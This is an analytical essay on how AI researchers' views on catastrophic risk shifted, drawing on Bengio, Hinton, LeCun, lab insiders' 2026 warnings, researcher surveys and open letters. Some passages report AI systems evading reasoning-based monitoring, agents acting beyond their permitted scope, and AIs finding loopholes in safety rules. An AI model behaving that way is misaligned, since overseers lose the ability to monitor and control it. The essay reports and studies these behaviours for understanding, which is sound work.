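Bengio's views changed more than Hinton's. In a 2017 TED talk he told his audience to set aside their fears about AI, because machines were very far from understanding the world as well as a two-year-old. Two years later he reviewed a draft of Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*, which sets out the alignment problem at length. In his August 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio recalled that he had understood Russell's arguments intellectually but had not taken in what they meant for his own career.

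Bengio thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, it would probably work quite differently from current methods, and society would enjoy large benefits long before any danger arrived. He does not claim to have found a flaw in Russell's case, but on those assumptions there was little for a researcher to do. He was glad that somebody was studying AI safety and went on with his own work.

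When ChatGPT came out, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, its command of language impressed him more than its mistakes reassured him, and he came to think that the best systems more or less passed the Turing test, which checks whether a machine can pass for human in conversation. GPT-4 then did noticeably better at deliberate reasoning, which researchers call "system 2" thinking. Bengio had argued in his papers that this would need further ingredients, but as far as he could tell, OpenAI had mainly added computing power and training. He had also spent more than two years on a method that might supply what was missing. His estimate of the time until human-level AI fell to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

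Here a specialist changed his mind because a prediction on record had failed. His new range is less well supported than his decision to revise the old one, because OpenAI had not told outsiders how it built GPT-4, and a scientist who believes his own method could close the gap may be inclined to think it is small.

Bengio did most of his reading about AI safety after this shock. In March he signed an open letter asking for a pause, then read further and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make a capable AI agent controllable. Russell's arguments were essential to his change of mind, since without them he would have seen a better chatbot only as good news. He had known them since 2019, but before the shock they had not changed his view that AI research was on a good path. Of the movement's own efforts, Russell's book is the most plausible contributor to the change, though any effect took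 about four years.

Bengio also credits Hinton's talk at Cambridge in May with explaining that human-level machines would quickly become superhuman because they could share knowledge much faster than people. Their changes of mind are therefore not fully independent, and treating them as two separate judgements counts a little of the evidence twice.

Most of the essay is about why changing his mind was so hard. Researchers want to believe that their work does good, and Bengio had built his identity on it, so he looked for comfort in reassuring arguments. He thought often of his grandchild, then 20 months old. He gave his family more weight in a later talk that FAR.AI published, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, saying he hadn't taken the arguments seriously until he thought about his children's and grandchild's future. This concern isn't evidence of how large the risk is, but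 it could explain why he stopped avoiding arguments he already knew. In the 2023 essay, which is closer to the event, he attributes the change more to the new systems.

A theory of psychological barriers can also be too convenient, because a convert can use it to attribute every disagreement to wounded pride. To his credit, Bengio avoided this and warned that confirmation bias and self-serving bias were probably still affecting his own thinking as well as his opponents'.

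The press also distorted the story. The BBC reported in a headline that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work, but he says he never told anyone that. He had said the situation was emotionally challenging for people who had built careers on AI. The New Statesman repeated "lost" as his word. Time wrote that he had a "visceral" reaction when he encountered ChatGPT, but by his own account he first looked for errors and grew worried gradually over a winter and spring.

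### LeCun's disagreement

LeCun had as good a claim to expertise as either of them, and had known Hinton for decades. In April 2023 he called an AI takeover very improbable and "preventable rather easily". He said he had no doubt that superhuman AI would eventually exist, but that current systems were "missing something big", because babies and animals understand how the world works and language models do not. He also said that Hinton had started thinking about the danger only a couple of months before. That was a reasonable warning against treating Hinton as an authority on AI risk, though it overlooked the 2015 remark.

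When the New Statesman asked Hinton for the best argument against his own position, he said it all depends on whether one thinks ChatGPT understands what it is saying. Hinton thinks it does, because he regards understanding as updating what one knows, with no inner essence behind it. LeCun thought that understanding required acting on the physical world. Hinton replied that astrophysicists understand black holes but cannot act on them. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere and Hinton's first employee at Google's Toronto laboratory, agreed with Hinton about most things, but told Toronto Life that language models only predict the next word and have no potential to go rogue.

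People can reason well and still weigh the same evidence differently. Under Bayes' rule, the new odds on a claim equal the old odds multiplied by how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose two scientists both start at odds of one to nine that scaling will work, meaning that larger versions of current systems will reach human-level intelligence. One thinks that explaining a joke takes real understanding, so a machine that can do it is nine times as likely if scaling works, and her odds become even. The other thinks a system could learn to explain jokes from patterns in text whether or not scaling works, so his odds barely move. These numbers are invented, but Hinton and LeCun seem to have differed in roughly this way.

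Each man's ratio came from a theory of intelligence he had held for years. Hinton believed that a thought is just a large pattern of neural activity, and had spent much of his career in a minority that most of his colleagues thought was wrong. An image-recognition network he built with two students vindicated him in 2012, which taught him to trust his intuition. Bengio's working hypothesis was that a few simple principles, like those of physics, might explain intelligence. If so, it makes sense that a simple method could achieve a lot with more computing power. People also disagreed about what ChatGPT's mistakes showed. Hinton compared them to the way people fill in old memories with plausible details, while others saw them as proof that there was no meaning behind the words.

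LeCun and Bengio also disagreed about control. LeCun said that machines would have no urge to preserve themselves unless engineers built it in, and that designers could write an objective to prevent bad behaviour. Bengio replied that in practice it is very hard to specify a reward that captures exactly what its author wants, because the system finds loopholes. By July 2024, after several debates with LeCun, he had developed this argument in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He argued that an AI given a goal and a set of safety rules in ordinary language poses no problem if it can easily reach the goal under every reasonable reading of the rules. If it can't, it has to search for a reading that allows it to reach the goal, much as a company's lawyers search a tax code, and a more intelligent system will be better at this search.

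Bengio makes the stronger argument here, because he could cite experience with reward functions, while LeCun's "rather easily" was a forecast about systems that nobody had built. Bengio's essay is less convincing when it argues that, because the stakes are so high, anyone who says not to worry needs very strong evidence. That follows only for readers who already find the basic case for danger plausible, and LeCun did not.

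In September 2026 LeCun was still calling large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, an article in the French outlet Alliancy. The models had improved enormously since 2023. If that did not change his mind, his position must rest on something most tasks cannot test, such as how the models learn about the physical world. He may be right about the route to human-level intelligence, but AI could still be dangerous. As OpenAI's chief scientist wrote that month, an AI could be dangerous with enough human abilities, even if it lacked some.

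### Warnings from inside the laboratories in 2026

On 6 September, that scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *An Alien Mind* (2026), the most technical of the year's warnings. He had been uneasy since mid-2023, when early results on training models to reason kept him and a colleague at the office overnight, wondering how to alert people to what was coming. He did not describe a change of mind. By 2026, internal results, which outsiders cannot check, had led him to expect that progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems increasingly drive their own development.

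Pachocki's evidence about monitoring is more specific. OpenAI mainly monitors its models by reading the reasoning they write out before answering. The company rewards the outcome of that reasoning and tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so that training gives models no direct incentive to hide anything in it. Pachocki reported that this method was becoming less dependable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AIs, and developers do have to supervise those messages. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing any of it down. He thought these problems might be fixable.

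He also cited security incidents that year in which AI agents acted outside their permitted scope. In one, OpenAI's agents followed a rule against manipulating people but acted against the spirit of their training in other ways. That looks much like the loophole-finding Bengio described, though a few incidents cannot show how a far more capable system would behave.

Pachocki concluded that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that over the same weekend OpenAI described how it was using AI to speed up its own research. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI pursued self-improving AI because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier. There is good reason to believe his admission that OpenAI's main method of checking its products is getting worse, because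 the company gains much less from it than it might gain from its chief scientist calling those products alarmingly powerful.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic two days later and offered a different sort of evidence, mainly testimony about his colleagues. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote in a post that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had drawn over 150 million views by 10 September, according to Fortune (2026). He said that executives and senior researchers sounded calmer in the press than in private. Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI* reported that he thought many people at OpenAI had not absorbed the stakes, and that Anthropic understood them but raced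 anyway because its leaders did not trust their rivals to hold back.

Coxon was in a good position to know what his colleagues said. He told Axios for its *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before his equity would have vested, so he had no shares whose value he could hope to raise. This makes his sincerity easier to accept, but it is no evidence that his colleagues were right.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence. According to NDTV, he thought the risk from present models was low but worried about recursive self-improvement, which he said was happening faster than the company had expected. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had described how the company's staff went from using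 chatbots for short pieces of code to using agents that write whole files. A measurable trend therefore supports the worry, but the 10% figure is a personal judgement that nobody outside the company can reconstruct. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic had no plan is more useful because his job puts him in a position to know.

Another Anthropic team leader, Samuel Marks, added that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. Perhaps they see more, or perhaps Anthropic, which has long presented itself as the laboratory most concerned with safety, attracted worried people from the start and promoted them. The computer scientist Cal Newport was scornful of the whole episode in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, where he recalled a former OpenAI engineer who had been certain in 2023 that runaway self-improvement was only months away. That prediction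 was badly wrong, so experience inside a laboratory evidently doesn't guarantee good judgment about timing.

### Scientists outside their own field

In 2023 Hinton was an almost perfect example of a scientist acting as one of Hayek's "carriers". At 10 Downing Street he told advisers to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that AI would destroy many jobs. Toronto Life reported that he recommended a universal basic income, while the New Statesman reported that he recommended a tax on companies' productivity gains. In both accounts he joked that nobody should tell Sunak it was called socialism, the idea whose spread Hayek had set out to explain. Hinton's work on neural networks gives him no special knowledge of tax or labour markets, and LeCun said Hinton's earlier predictions about jobs had been "totally wrong".

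Hinton was speaking within his field when he compared how digital networks and brains share knowledge. Pachocki was too when he explained why models were getting harder to monitor, but he went outside his field when he asked governments for mandatory safety standards and international coordination. LeCun also went outside his field when he wrote that AI would save the world.

It is harder to say who is an expert on whether machines will escape human control, because no discipline has studied the question long enough to have proven experts. Bengio acknowledged this in 2023, writing that AI researchers are used to running experiments but have to reason more like social scientists here, because nobody has experience with machines more capable than people. He also opened his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* by saying that he was not an ethics expert.

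Bengio then spent a great deal of time on the subject. By July 2024 he was chairing an international scientific report on AI safety with more than 70 experts, and was writing about treaties. Some of this writing draws on technical knowledge. A treaty needs some way to verify compliance, and software is easy to hide, but only a few firms supply the advanced chips, so governments might be able to enforce rules through the hardware. Whether rival powers would sign such a treaty is a political question, and a diplomat would be a better guide to it.

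People who listened to these scientists did not always distinguish between the subjects they spoke about. Toronto Life reported that within months of leaving Google, Hinton had discussed AI with a European commissioner, American senators and the White House, and the New York Times editorial board had asked for his help with its policies on AI-generated material. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, told the magazine that people took notice because it is rare to see anyone change sides. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) called the warnings from Anthropic impossible to validate, but urged members of Congress to listen to them because of who had made them.

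Axios is closer to Hayek's secondhand dealer in ideas than Hinton or Bengio were when they changed their minds, because it passed on a claim it could not assess. But Hayek expected ideas to take many years to reach politics, and Hinton's seem to have reached it sooner. Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, invited Hinton to a dinner that lasted two and a half hours. Before the end of 2023, Trudeau's government had issued a voluntary code of conduct for AI companies, which Toronto Life says drew partly on that conversation.

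## Ten years of surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, asking mostly the same questions each time. Between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, the date by which researchers expected human-level AI moved more than a decade earlier, but their estimates of the risk changed much less.

### The four surveys

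AI Impacts emailed surveys to people who had recently published at leading machine-learning venues. It asked when there would be a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. It also asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something comparably bad, and whether society should prioritize AI safety research more. The sample sizes below come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The dates and most of the 2024 results come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026.

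| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Year with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | Median chance of extinction or similar | Want more safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 5% | 49% |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 5% | 69% |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 5% | 70% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 10% | 72% |

The figures in the risk column come from two different questions. In 2016 AI Impacts asked about "extremely bad" long-run outcomes, such as human extinction. The later figures come from a question it added in 2022, about AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

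Researchers' expected date hardly changed in the six years before the summer of 2022, although GPT-3 came out in that time. It moved by 12 years between the second and third surveys, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, and had moved another five by the end of 2024. Most of the shift happened around the time Hinton and Bengio changed their own estimates.

Portfolio reports that the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. Eight years of that 27-year drop came from the passage of time, so researchers moved the expected date 19 years earlier.

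Researchers gave much later dates when AI Impacts asked about jobs instead of tasks. In the 2022 survey, they gave machines an even chance of being able to fully automate every occupation by 2164. That date moved to 2116 in 2023, as Korzekwa, Grace and their colleagues reported in a journal, and then to 2098 in 2024. The later dates for jobs are strange, because a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than a person could presumably do every job. In 2024 the two dates were still 56 years apart, with high-level machine intelligence at 2042 and full automation of jobs at 2098. That gap is almost three times as large as the shift in the date for high-level machine intelligence since 2016, and the researchers who ran the survey don't know why it is so large. The 2042 date deserves little weight as a forecast, but both dates moved sharply earlier after 2022, and that shift is easier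 to trust.

### Why the risk estimates moved less

The median estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 5% in the first three surveys and 10% in 2024, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from one round number to the next when only a few people change their answers. In 2024, 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%, so the median only just reached that figure. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported that the share in 2023 was between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question.

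AI Impacts' *FAQ* adds that in 2023 the project asked four versions of the question, and that one already had a median answer of 10%. Researchers probably became somewhat more worried between 2023 and 2024, but the evidence that they became twice as worried is poor.

If researchers were responding to new systems, it makes sense that their forecast dates moved further than their risk estimates. The chance that AI eventually causes a catastrophe is the chance that someone builds a sufficiently advanced system multiplied by the chance that such a system causes one. ChatGPT was evidence about how soon such a system might arrive, but much weaker evidence about whether people could control it.

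Suppose a researcher in 2022 thinks human-level AI has a 20% chance of arriving within 20 years, a 95% chance of arriving eventually, and a 10% chance of being catastrophic if it arrives. She would then put the chance of a catastrophe at 2% within 20 years (0.20 × 0.10) and 9.5% at any time (0.95 × 0.10).

She then tries ChatGPT, and judges that such a chatbot was four times as likely to appear by now if human-level AI is less than 20 years away than if it is further away. Her odds on the short timeline rise from 1:4 to 4:4, or from 20% to 50%. She thinks the chatbot was equally likely to appear whether or not future systems will be controllable, so the 10% does not change. Her chance of a catastrophe within 20 years rises from 2% to 5%, while her chance of one at any time barely changes. If AI Impacts asked her about the risk without a deadline, she would round her answer to 10% both before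 and after trying ChatGPT, even though she now has good reason to worry more about the next two decades.

Evidence about control would affect her differently. Suppose she reads that AI agents got around their safeguards in a test, and thinks this was three times as likely if advanced systems will be catastrophic as if they won't. Her odds that they will be go from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 25%, and her estimate of the chance of a catastrophe at any time rises to about 24%.

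A good argument can have the same effect if it draws her attention to something she had overlooked. How much it should change her mind depends partly on how she came to hear it. If advocates would have found an equally convincing argument whether or not AI was dangerous, she learns nothing from the fact that they found one and has to judge the argument entirely on its content.

Across the surveys, researchers' predicted dates changed a lot, but their risk estimates changed little. A large rise in risk estimates with no change in dates would have been good evidence that researchers had accepted the movement's arguments about control. Those arguments may still have made researchers more worried, while reassuring developments, such as chatbots that mostly follow instructions, made them less worried by a similar amount.

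Support for safety research, by contrast, rose from about half of researchers in 2016 to 69% in 2022, before ChatGPT, and has hardly changed since. Neither timelines nor the median estimate of the risk had changed much by 2022, so they can't explain the rise. Of the survey results, this rise is the most consistent with the movement's outreach having had an effect. In those years people began to publish on AI safety at ordinary conferences, which funders and advocates had worked to bring about. But AI had also begun to cause visible harm, and people can want more safety research without believing that AI might cause extinction. In the 2024 survey, 83% of respondents said that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while only 46% said the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals.

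Researchers also disagreed about what to do. In 2024, they were asked which global pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. 34% chose faster, 29% chose the current pace and 34% chose slower. The share who wanted a much slower pace rose from 5% to 9%.

### Who answers these surveys

In 2024, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies. It dropped people it had invited by mistake and analysed the other 1,580. About nine out of ten people did not respond, so the result could be badly wrong if people with strong views were more likely to reply.

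*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an extreme example of how much a survey's results can depend on who answers it. It describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event on AI existential risk. Before the event, the audience's median answer was between 40% and 60%, while the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 5% on nearly the same risk question. Part of the difference comes from changes to the question and two more years of AI progress, but people who attend a talk on existential risk are also not a representative sample.

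AI Impacts invited everyone who had published at certain venues to take its surveys. In 2023 it checked for bias and found that most groups replied at similar rates. It could compare groups by characteristics it already knew, such as career stage, but not by what non-respondents thought about AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about how far their field can go, which would make the forecast dates too early.

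Another bias probably makes the surveys' forecasts too late. According to Portfolio, the survey team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues that AI Impacts draws on. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Academics were more sceptical than researchers at the leading companies that AI could improve itself explosively. Company researchers see systems that others haven't seen yet, but they also chose to work where many people expect rapid progress, so their views may come from their evidence, their colleagues or both.

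AI Impacts also changed its sample in 2023, recruiting from six venues rather than from NeurIPS and ICML as it had in 2016 and 2022, so some of that year's jump could come from asking different people. This probably doesn't explain most of a 12-year shift, especially as the date moved again in 2024 with the same six venues.

The 2024 results were well over a year old when they came out, and AI had advanced a great deal by then. For the most recent poll, Cybernews, a technology news site, questioned only 103 researchers online in the first nine days of October 2026, as Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reported. Some 22% said artificial general intelligence already existed, another 24% expected it within two years and 19% expected it in three to five years. But 52% thought it needed a fundamental breakthrough, so some of them must also have thought it already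 existed or was at most five years away. Nearly 40% wanted companies to slow the development of the most advanced systems, not far above the 34% who preferred a slower pace in 2024. It is unclear how Cybernews found its respondents, and its questions differed from those asked in 2024, so this is only weak evidence that opinion on slowing down has changed little.

### Whether sceptics simply don't know the arguments

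Many people in AI safety suspect that researchers who dismiss the risk have never heard the arguments for it. Field tried to check this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and 111 took part. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers, most of whom came from the fellowship programme that supported his study. He used a language model to extract common objections from 42 transcripts of Gates's 2022 interviews, turned nine of these objections into statements, and asked participants how much they agreed with each.

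Field found two clusters of opinion. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. The rest saw advanced AI as a potentially uncontrollable agent that would develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and tended to think technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

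The clusters are tendencies, and many respondents held views from each. Seventy-seven per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both, which is reasonable because a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve attention.

Field also asked how well people knew certain terms. Only 47% said they knew the alignment problem well or fairly well. The figure was 23% for scalable oversight, ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. It was 21% for instrumental convergence, the technical name for the instrumental incentives argument that Gates had put to researchers. Just 8% knew coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed.

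The abstract says that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, which is wrong by the paper's own figures. Sixty-three per cent had either never heard of it or only heard of it, so the other 37% knew at least a little about it. Forty-three per cent of Field's respondents had also either never heard of or only heard of empirical risk minimisation, a standard idea in machine-learning theory. Not knowing a term is weak evidence that someone doesn't know the idea behind it. Most respondents were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, but 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control would emerge in advanced AI, which is more or less what the term means.

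People who knew the terms were more worried. Among those who knew scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. But the overall relationship was weak, although Field calls it strong in the conclusion. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with thinking that the risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers.

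The few safety researchers in the sample may account for much of the remaining correlation between knowledge of AI safety and concern about it. They know the vocabulary from their work, and many chose that work because they were worried. There could be a weaker effect of the same kind among the other respondents, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. The correlation therefore doesn't establish whether the knowledge or the concern came first.

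Field ran an experiment in which he randomly assigned participants to read one of four short texts. Three warned about advanced technology: an excerpt from Stuart Russell on alignment, an older essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and part of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of AI's near future. The fourth was a Wired article about AI that mentioned neither general intelligence nor existential risk. After reading, participants were very slightly more concerned on average, but the differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

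If ignorance caused the scepticism, reading Russell should have reduced it. But the texts took less than five minutes to read, and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each text. An experiment that small could detect only a large effect. It shows only that reading a page of Russell doesn't immediately persuade sceptics.

Well-informed people also disagree, as LeCun and Bengio still did after several debates. Some researchers have no opinion about AI risk, or only a casual one, probably because they know little about it. But Field's results give little reason to think that most sceptics would change their minds if they knew more.

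### Forecasters who argued for weeks

In the spring of 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting, tested what happens when informed people discuss the risk at length. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger et al., 2024) describes the project. FRI paid 22 people to take part, half of them concerned about AI and half sceptical. The concerned participants were all specialists in the subject, and most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. For eight weeks the participants read background material, explained their reasoning and questioned each other.

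At the end, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group had moved much towards the other. The organisers didn't think the participants had failed to engage or to understand each other's arguments.

Participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best questions they found was whether an independent evaluator would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected that learning the answer would narrow the twenty-percentage-point gap between the two groups by only about one point. The groups had fairly similar expectations for the next few years, so events in those years could not do much to settle the argument.

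The remaining disagreement was mostly a difference in outlook. The sceptics thought that a claim as extraordinary as human extinction needed very strong evidence, and they expected the world to change slowly and people to adapt. The concerned participants thought that building something more intelligent than humans was dangerous by default, so they wanted evidence that it would be safe. The groups' forecasts were closer for the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would have severe negative effects on humanity in that time, including a large fall in population or very low well-being.

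The 22 participants were chosen because they disagreed, so they don't represent any wider group. People with no firm opinion might have been much easier to persuade. But eight weeks of paid discussion barely changed these participants' views, so a one-hour conversation is unlikely to change those of confident sceptics very much.

FRI now also runs a larger panel, which it surveys repeatedly. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. For example, the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040, while a quarter of the experts gave it 81% or more and another quarter gave it 30% or less.

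FRI had to correct how it presented one of the panel's results. A reader pointed out in the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, FRI's announcement on the effective altruism forum, that the report had treated a prediction about panelists' views as the probability of a scenario. The average expert predicted that 23% of panelists would say, in 2030, that the world most closely resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress. That is different from giving the scenario a 23% chance, because the panelists could all end up agreeing.

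In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked its survey panel when an AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert thought this had an even chance of happening by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. The public's median was 2037. Elsewhere that year, FRI concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. So the superforecasters, who mostly don't work on AI, were closer than the experts to what FRI thought the evidence implied.

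AI Impacts' surveys are weak evidence of the same thing. If people use their evidence well, the direction of their next forecast revision should be unpredictable, because they would already have accounted for any predictable change. Yet the expected date moved earlier in each of the three surveys after the first. Three moves would all go in the same direction by chance one time in four, so this proves little by itself, but together with FRI's finding it suggests that researchers have been slow to respond to evidence. That is a reason to doubt that AI safety advocates talked them into excessively short timelines. It is little evidence about whether they underestimate the danger, since FRI measured progress on tasks.

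### How to tell persuasion from evidence

If people in AI safety persuaded researchers, the researchers they reached through interviews, calls, talks or reading should have changed their minds more than similar researchers they didn't reach, even in a year when AI hardly advanced. If researchers changed their minds because of evidence, both groups should have changed by about the same amount, and soon after a major advance.

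To apply this test, someone would choose at random which researchers to reach and keep the rest as a control group, which Gates's interviews lacked. Both groups would answer the same questions before and after the outreach. The change in the control group's answers measures the effect of new systems and of everything else that both groups saw. Subtracting it from the change in the other group's answers leaves the effect of the outreach.

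Bengio had known the main arguments for years, but acted on them only when GPT-4 made human-level AI seem near. If many researchers are like him, outreach would appear to do nothing for years, and then the people it had reached would react more strongly to the next advance than others would. A study that stopped after six months would miss this. People who hear an argument also repeat it to colleagues in the comparison group, which makes the effect of outreach look smaller than it is.

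No existing study meets these conditions, but some data show that one-to-one conversations can't explain why the expected date moved by 12 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Gates had interviewed only 97 people by then, while AI Impacts had nearly 20,000 addresses on its list in 2024. The timing fits the new systems much better. It also fits the public warnings and press coverage of 2023, which reached almost everyone in the field at once, so there are hardly any researchers who missed them to compare with.

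Gates's interviews and the 2022 survey came close to providing a real test by accident. Both drew on people who had been at NeurIPS or ICML the year before. Gates interviewed 97 of them, and the survey covered thousands. Someone could have asked the interviewees AI Impacts' questions, asked them again in 2023, and compared their answers with those of similar researchers whom Gates never contacted. The sample was big enough to detect a large difference, though not a small one.

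Field's experiment is the closest to a proper test of persuasion because he randomly assigned what participants read. It found no clear effect from a few minutes of reading. FRI's project involved much more intensive contact, but neither side changed its views much. Together with the surveys, these results suggest that new systems changed when researchers expect human-level AI, and that argument has done little to change how dangerous they think it will be. Argument may have done more to make safety research respectable, since support for it rose before 2022, but nobody recorded which of the surveyed researchers the movement had reached.

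FRI surveys the same panel repeatedly, so it could run the test by asking members what contact they'd had with AI safety organisations. A good time to do this was November 2026, when METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported that AI development at Anthropic was going roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), some observers who had been more sceptical partly changed their minds that autumn, and the report was the most influential new evidence. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company to produce it. But Anthropic redacted the most important data as commercially sensitive, so outsiders who revised their views because of the report had to trust METR's account of the data.

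## Public statements signed by scientists and AI company staff

People worried about advanced AI have published open letters since 2015, partly to show officials and journalists that serious scientists share their concern. The letters are usually a paragraph or two with a list of names, so readers can check even less in them than in METR's report.

### Five letters and a paper

The table compares the five best-known letters. The early signature counts come from a notice by the Cambridge research centre CSER, *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), Fortune (2023), AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), and akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the 2026 list as it stood on the first day. The later counts come from the organisers, a Center for AI Safety newsletter and, for 2026, the blogger Willison (2026).

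| Date | Organiser | What the signatories wanted | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Future of Life Institute | Research on making AI robust and beneficial | Over 70 at first, 11,251 later |
| March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Over 1,100 at first, 31,810 later |
| May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Global priority for reducing the risk of extinction from AI | Hundreds |
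| October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | A ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public supports it | Over 700 at first, over 50,000 later |
| July 2026 | Employees of AI companies | US support for an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development | 1,134 at first, 1,324 later |

The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) committed its signatories to very little. It said that researchers should look for ways to gain AI's benefits "while avoiding its potential pitfalls". Stuart Russell and the three founders of DeepMind signed it alongside Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Yann LeCun also signed, as CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* reported, although he later dismissed the fear of an AI takeover.

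The institute's next letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called for a pause that would have cost companies money. It also called for new regulators, liability rules for harm caused by AI and more public money for safety research. Nine days after the letter's date, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the letter did not call for a halt to all AI research or to products already on the market. Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak signed the letter, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not. Two months later, all three signed the extinction statement, which did not ask them to stop anything.

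In October 2025 the institute again made a firm demand and sought a different kind of signatory. Hinton and Bengio signed again, but *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gave equal prominence to the Trump ally Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a former president of Ireland and two actors.

Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta made up about 98% of the first day's signatories to the July 2026 letter. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, all signed it. The signatories wrote that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to control the pace of the whole industry. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

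In September 2026 Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and others published a paper on an intelligence explosion, the very rapid progress that might follow once AI systems improve themselves. Co-authoring a paper means taking responsibility for its reasoning, which signing a letter does not require. But all four had already taken public positions, Hinton and Bengio by signing the 2023 and 2025 statements, and Pachocki and Clark by signing the July letter.

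### What a signature conveys

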